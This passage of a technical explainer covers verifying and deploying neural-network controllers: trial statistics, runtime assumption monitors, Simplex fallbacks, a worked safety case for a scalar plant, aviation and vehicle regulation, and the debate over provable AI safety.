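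A controller certified after training has also run on hardware. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) proved a region of attraction for a network that balances a small two-wheeled robot. Because the robot's motors accept at most 2 volts, no controller can make it globally stable. In 40-second physical tests, the network held position and followed a moving target better than a linear controller. The proof uses a linear model that omits the play in the gears, so testing the certificate directly would mean starting the real robot at many points near the edge of the certified region.

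### What failure-free trials can establish

Suppose a machine completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on p, which is close to 3/n for large n:

| Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
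| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The ten safe runs of DDPG 3 in the covered hallway do not rule out a crash rate of one in four. Showing that the failure probability is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million with one failure. At one minute per trial, 3 million trials would take 5.7 years of continuous testing.

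The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Suppose the floor is shiny on 2 percent of days and every run on a shiny floor fails. An engineer who does all 300 runs on one day has a 98 percent chance of seeing no failure and reporting a bound of 1 percent, half the true rate. Spreading the runs over 300 days reduces the chance of missing the problem to about 0.2 percent.

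Stress tests need separate records because their conditions are deliberately unusual, so their failure rate does not estimate the failure rate in service. The test count also restarts whenever the network changes. Cao and colleagues point out that even compressing a network after verification invalidates its statistical guarantee.

A proof can reduce the amount of testing if checking its assumptions is easier than measuring how often a rare failure occurs. An engineer cannot directly observe a one-in-a-million crash rate, but a computer can compare the model's predictions with the machine's behavior at every time step.

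### Monitor the assumptions during operation

Controllers that act on innovations already compute the most useful signal for a monitor. If the proof limits the model error to δ(|x| + |u|) and outside disturbances to D, every innovation must satisfy

|innovation| ≤ δ(|x| + |u|) + D,

plus an allowance for sensor noise. A larger innovation shows that at least one of these limits is wrong.

Such an alarm can come late. The scalar plant with u = −0.7x has an exact model and disturbances of up to 0.4, so the alarm threshold is 0.4. If a heavy load then raises the plant's coefficient from 1.2 to 1.8, the state grows by 10 percent per step. The innovation is 0.6 times the previous state, so from a starting state of 0.1 the alarm sounds only after 21 steps, when the state is 0.74. With an actuator limit of 1, the loaded plant can recover only from states up to 0.75.

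A better monitor also checks whether the innovations depend on the state. An outside disturbance should not, so a run of innovations that are each about 0.6 times the previous state indicates that the plant has changed, even if each innovation is small.

Sensor offsets are hard to detect from innovations. If the sensor in this example always reads 0.1 too high, the offset affects both the prediction and the next measurement, so the innovation shifts by only −0.02. Detecting the offset requires a second sensor or a known reference position.

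Delay and saturation need their own monitors. The delay monitor can use time stamps to compare the age of each measurement and the number of updates the computer has missed in a row with the limits in the proof. Time stamps do not include the motor's lag, so this monitor must also compare commands with the measured motion. The saturation monitor records the difference between the commanded and applied inputs and how long the actuator has been at its limit.

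Each threshold is a compromise between late alarms and false ones. At 50 checks per second, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 produces 18 false alarms per hour.

### Switch while the fallback can still recover

An alarm is useful only if the machine can respond in time. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the machine leaves the set of states from which that controller can recover it.

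The switching threshold has to allow for reaction time. Suppose the scalar plant has its normal coefficient of 1.2, an actuator limit of 1 and disturbances of up to 0.4, so the fallback −0.7x can recover from any state below 3. In the worst case, a faulty network pushes the wrong way as hard as it can until the fallback takes over:

| Steps until the fallback acts | Switch below, if the network can command up to 1 | Switch below, if it can command up to 0.5 |
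|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| 2 | no safe threshold | 0.71 |
| 3 | no safe threshold | no safe threshold |

If the network has full authority and the monitor takes two steps to react, the network can move the state from 0 to 1.4 and then to 3.08, so even switching at zero would be too late. A built-in limit on the size of the network's output gives the monitor an extra step. A Lipschitz bound alone does not provide this limit.

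Switching back to the network too early is risky for the same reason as frequent network updates. The fallback should keep control until the state is small and the alarm has cleared. If the fallback has an observer, the observer has to run all the time so that its estimate is accurate when the fallback takes over.

The fallback also has to work under the condition that triggered the alarm. Feedback of −0.7x would not stabilize the machine under the heavy load. Feedback of −1.5x would be better because it shrinks the state to 0.3 of its size at each step, with or without the load, as long as the actuator does not saturate.

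A simple controller with a certificate is not always more robust. In the quadrotor tests by Curcio and colleagues, the certified linear controller was the one that failed in front of the fan. An engineer should therefore test the fallback alone with added load, delay and wind, and then force the switch at the threshold while the network issues its worst permitted command.

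## State a deployment claim that the evidence supports

Once the fallback has passed its tests, an engineer has proofs, error bounds, test records and monitors. Someone else, often a regulator or a customer, then has to decide whether they justify running the machine. An assurance case is the written argument for that decision. Many industries call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as "a structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

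For a learned controller, the argument needs a claim about the machine, the assumptions behind the claim, evidence for each assumption, and an action to take if an assumption fails. The action is easy to forget because a proof does not contain one. But a proof does not cover what happens when its assumptions fail, and they may well fail while the machine is in service.

### Four claims, from weak to strong

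A "neural controller with a stability guarantee" could mean any of the first three claims in this table. The example is the scalar plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with the controller u = −1.2x, clipped between −1 and 1.

| Claim | In the example | Further evidence it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is bounded | The command changes by at most 1.2 per unit of state and never exceeds 1 in size | None about the plant | The controller u = +1.2x, clipped the same way, has the same bounds and drives the state away |
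| The model loop is stable | With a = 1.2 and no disturbance, every state below 5 in size returns to zero | A model of the plant and actuator | The real plant differs from the model |
| The loop is stable for a stated set of plants | With a anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3 and no disturbance, every state below 3.3 in size returns to zero | A bound on the model error | A disturbance pushes the state past a physical limit |
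| The machine stays in its safe set under stated conditions | See the worked claim below | Limits on disturbances, starting states, sensing and timing, and a definition of harm | Conditions leave the stated range |

Shin and colleagues' humanoid policy supports the claim that the network is bounded, and it has also been run in some short tests. Barbara and colleagues' Youla-REN policies support the claim that the control loop is stable in the model, and their cart-pole design extends that claim to a range of pole masses. A safety filter can support the claim that the system stays in the safe set without any of the other three claims, because its proof does not depend on the network.

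The training method also affects which claims can be supported. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the closed-loop guarantees of common learning methods. They list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error without a model of the plant. They list constraint satisfaction for networks that imitate a predictive controller, provided that safety margins or a correction step handle the imitation error.

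### A complete claim for the scalar plant

Suppose the machine causes harm only if the state exceeds 3 in size. The claim is that a machine that starts with |x| ≤ 2.6 never leaves that range, and that from the sixteenth step on it stays within 0.223 of zero. It rests on these assumptions:

- The growth factor a is between 1.1 and 1.3 at every step.
- The disturbance w is at most 0.2 in size.
- The actuator delivers every command up to 1 in size, within the same step.
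- At every step, the controller receives the true state and issues −1.2x, clipped at ±1.

The plant, the controller and the limits are symmetric, so it is enough to prove the claim for x ≥ 0.

1. Up to x = 0.833 (1/1.2), the controller does not clip. The next state is (a − 1.2)x + w, which is at most 0.1x + 0.2 in size and therefore at most 0.283.
2. Above 0.833, the command is −1, so the next state is at most 1.3x − 1 + 0.2 = 1.3x − 0.8. At x = 2.6 this gives 2.58.
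3. In the clipped range, the next state is also at least 1.1 × 0.833 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.283, so the state cannot overshoot far to the other side.
4. The next state is therefore never more than 2.58 in size, and the set |x| ≤ 2.6 is invariant.
5. For the settling part, 1.3x − 0.8 is smaller than x for every x below 2.67. A state that starts at 2.6 falls slowly at first, to 2.58, 2.55 and 2.52, but it is below 0.833 after at most 13 steps.
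6. From then on, each state is at most 0.1 times the previous one plus 0.2. This bound tends to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222, and three more steps bring it below 0.223.

Every step uses the worst values of a and w, so both may change while the machine is running.

This proof is about one particular controller. A built-in guarantee lets the designer replace that controller with a network and keep the safety part almost for free. Let the network have a built-in output limit of 1 and a Lipschitz bound of 1.2. The set stays invariant if

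u(x) + 1.3x ≤ 2.4 for every x from 0 to 2.6,

together with the mirror-image condition for negative x. The network's command can fall by at most 1.2 per unit of x, while the term 1.3x rises by 1.3. The left side therefore always increases with x and is largest at x = 2.6, where the condition requires a command of −0.98 or lower. So the designer evaluates the network at 2.6 and at −2.6, and if both commands are strong enough, the set is invariant for every state in between. After retraining, the designer repeats only those two evaluations.

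With a Lipschitz bound of 5, two evaluations would prove nothing about the states between them. In either case, the checks would not support the claim about settling, because a network could pass both and still let the state come to rest at 1.

The claim has very little margin. No controller could guarantee an invariant range beyond 2.67 for this plant, so 2.6 is close to the maximum. The table shows how far each assumption can move by itself before the set stops being invariant, compared with a more modest claim about states up to 2.0:

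| Quantity | Assumed | Limit for states up to 2.6 | Limit for states up to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest growth factor | 1.3 | 1.307 | 1.4 |
| Largest disturbance | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Weakest actuator | 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The modest claim is the better one to deploy unless the machine has to start beyond 2.0, because the stronger claim would no longer hold if an actuator lost 3 percent of its strength.

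If each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the range of 2.6 remains invariant because the controller still issues its full command near the edge. But the state settles only to within 0.36 of zero.

### Break the claim

If a heavier load raises the growth factor to 1.45 and the disturbance stays at its outward limit, the state goes from 2 to 2.10, 2.25, 2.46, 2.76 and then 3.20, where it causes harm, even though the controller's Lipschitz bound and output limit still hold. An ordinary test near the operating point would also reveal little, because a run that starts within 0.8 of zero still settles, to within 0.27 instead of 0.22. If the machine has to carry such loads, the designer can prove the smaller claim that the states up to 1.7 form an invariant set for growth factors up to 1.45.

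With the original load restored and each command arriving one step late, the loop is unstable near zero for every growth factor in the range, because the feedback factor of 1.2 exceeds 1, the upper limit for a one-step delay. With a = 1.2, no disturbance and a starting state of 0.1, the state oscillates more and more widely until the actuator limit stops the growth, with peaks of up to 1.2. The state never settles but stays within the safe set, so an alarm that only compares the state with the safety limit would not go off.

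Starting near the edge is dangerous because no command reaches the actuator during the first step. With a = 1.3 and the worst disturbance, a machine that starts at 2 reaches 2.8 after one step and passes 3 at the fifth. Weaker feedback, with a factor between 0.3 and 1, would stabilize the delayed loop near zero, but the designer would have to redo the invariant-set proof with the command in transit included in the state.

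### A table to reuse

The table lists the assumptions with their limits from the worked claim. For another machine, the numbers and some of the responses will differ.

| Assumption | Evidence before deployment | Monitor in service | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has slope at most 1.2 and output at most 1 | Its construction, with both bounds recalculated from the weights on the device | Checksum of the weights, range check on every command | Reject the file and run the fallback |
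| Growth factor from 1.1 to 1.3 | Tests with the lightest and heaviest permitted loads | Load measurement before the start, then the innovation test below | Refuse to start, or switch to a fallback that can handle the load |
| Disturbance at most 0.2 | Measurements in the worst permitted conditions | Innovation test | Switch to the fallback and end the task |
| Actuator delivers up to 1 | Bench tests when hot and with a weak power supply | Comparison of commanded and measured effort | Reduce the permitted range of states |
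| No delay of a whole step | Timing of the complete path, including the motor | Time stamps, comparison of commands with motion | Switch to a slower controller that tolerates delay |
| Correct state reading | Calibration against a reference | Second sensor | Use the second sensor and end the task |
| Start within 2.6 | Start procedure | State check before the network takes over | Keep the network off |

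The last column does not include "Switch off the power" because this plant is unstable, and without a command its state grows by up to 30 percent per step. A machine with no safe way to stop needs a fallback that keeps controlling it.

The innovation test appears twice because it checks exactly what the proof needs. The proof uses the growth factor and the disturbance only through the inequality

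|x(t+1) − 1.2 x(t) − u(t)| ≤ 0.1 |x(t)| + 0.2.

The proof covers any step whose innovation is within the limit for the current state, whatever the true load is. In the heavy-load example, the first innovation is 0.7 and the limit at that state is 0.4, so the alarm sounds immediately. But by then the state is 2.1, and no controller is guaranteed to bring the loaded machine back from beyond 1.78. The load therefore has to be measured before the machine starts.

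Prebet and colleagues obtain tests of this kind automatically with ModelPlex, a method that turns a proved model into a formula relating each value to the next. In their introductory example, a car at a positive position p picks a new velocity v at least every T seconds and must never reach position zero. The resulting test is p + Tv > 0. At 10 metres with T = 0.5 seconds, it accepts any velocity above −20 metres per second. A companion tool, VeriPhy, generates code for the monitor and the switch to the fallback, with machine arithmetic that is also proved correct.

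### Aviation guidance in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no final rules for machine learning yet. It published its first proposal in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March, EASA had not yet responded to them in September, and a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

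In the meantime, applicants work from a concept paper. In its second issue, from 2024, EASA lists numbered objectives for the learning process. The right-hand column is an assessment of what a built-in Lipschitz bound could add:

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | Contribution of a built-in bound |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Metrics for stability and robustness, with acceptable levels | It can serve as one of the metrics |
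| LM-04 | A limit on how much worse the network does on new data | Little by itself |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model over its whole operating domain | Direct evidence, for every input |
| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog | Useful only if the conditions change the input slightly |
| IMP-04 | No harmful effect from converting or compressing the network | None until someone recalculates the bound |

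Control engineers could easily misread the word "stability" in LM-12. It refers to how the network's output reacts to fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, not to whether the aircraft's control loop is stable. Evidence for LM-12 therefore supports only the weakest of the four claims.

These objectives neither list built-in guarantees as accepted evidence nor exclude them. For robustness, the concept paper calls formal methods promising but currently limited to local evaluations. A built-in Lipschitz bound is global, so it could fill part of that gap, but the applicant would still have to run the required test cases. In a 2023 project, EASA and Collins Aerospace had already tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. They found that the methods were useful for checking stability and robustness but needed further development for larger networks.

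The limit that LM-04 requires is hard to supply. The concept paper gives a standard formula based on VC dimension, a measure of a model's complexity. For a model with a VC dimension of 10,000 and a million training examples, the formula allows the error on new data to exceed the training error by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

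In June, EASA (2026) released a new issue of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. In a September paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. An applicant with a network certificate but no analysis of the control loop would have no good answer to the second question.

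For now, criticality is the larger obstacle. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B, C and D as the consequences become milder. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept machine learning only outside levels A and B, and only if training is supervised and finished before operation. A network that stabilizes an airliner would normally be at level A.

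The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a method of compliance that it approved for a small level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA also wants evidence about the deployed model as well as its development. The characteristics it lists include sensitivity, which a Lipschitz bound limits.

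The two authorities are likely to converge on a joint standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to supervised learning without adaptation in service, up to level C. That scope would include a network that imitates a predictive controller, like the one for the chemical reactor, but not the walking policies, which are trained by reinforcement learning. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is not due until mid-2027.

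### Road vehicles and machinery

The rules for driverless vehicles are further along. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for them (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation accompanies it. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run an audited safety management system over the vehicle's whole life. Their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

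Sidley notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. Manufacturers can therefore choose their evidence, which could include a network certificate. But the safety case covers the whole vehicle, so the certificate could support only one step in the argument. The credibility criteria matter more for learned controllers because so many of their stability and safety results come from simulation. A June 2026 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain.

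The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". That wording clearly covers a controller that keeps learning, but less clearly covers one with frozen weights. The regulation also requires that such a machine never act beyond its defined task and movement space. This is close to the claim that the machine stays in its safe set, which a bound on the network alone would not establish.

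### The dispute over provable safety in the physical world

Some researchers want arguments like the worked claim to become the standard for advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In the scalar example, the world model is the plant equation with its limits, the specification is |x| ≤ 3, and the proof is the six-step argument. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency pursues the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directs and which started with £59 million.

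Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that it applies to the physical world only as well as the model describes that world. He expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods at best. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pathogen, a useful model would have to include human biology in more detail than anyone can achieve, and nobody could measure the starting conditions. The heavy load is a small-scale example of the same problem. The proof was correct, and even a better prover would not have found that the growth factor was 1.45.

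Defenders of the proposal answer that a world model only has to allow a range of behaviours wide enough to contain the real one, as the interval from 1.1 to 1.3 does, without predicting which behaviour will occur. They also propose comparing the model with reality during operation and switching to a safe fallback when the two disagree. And every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, so it is better to write them down where others can criticize them.

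We can test this answer on the scalar plant by adding a one-step delay that the model omits. When the state starts at 0.1 with no disturbance, the innovation test raises the alarm at the seventh step. The state is then only 0.23, which leaves plenty of time to switch to a controller that tolerates delay. If the same machine starts at 2 with a = 1.3 and the worst disturbance, the alarm comes after one step, when the state is 2.8 and no controller is guaranteed to recover it. Monitoring can therefore make up for an incomplete world model, but only when the first unexpected deviation is small compared with the room for recovery.

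In the car study, the filters of Prebet and colleagues worked although the simulator did not follow their model exactly. The researchers still call the gap between model and simulator an important roadblock, even though the test involved only two cars in a single lane and ran in software that anyone can inspect.

Scale is a separate difficulty, since networks of a few hundred neurons and plants with a dozen state variables are already hard to verify with existing programs. Even so, Dickson's objection is much weaker for a car or a quadrotor than for a pathogen. An engineer can weigh the load, time the motor and fence off the workspace so that real conditions match the model more closely. For an AI system that acts through people, markets or biology, neither side has shown how to obtain limits comparable to |w| ≤ 0.2.
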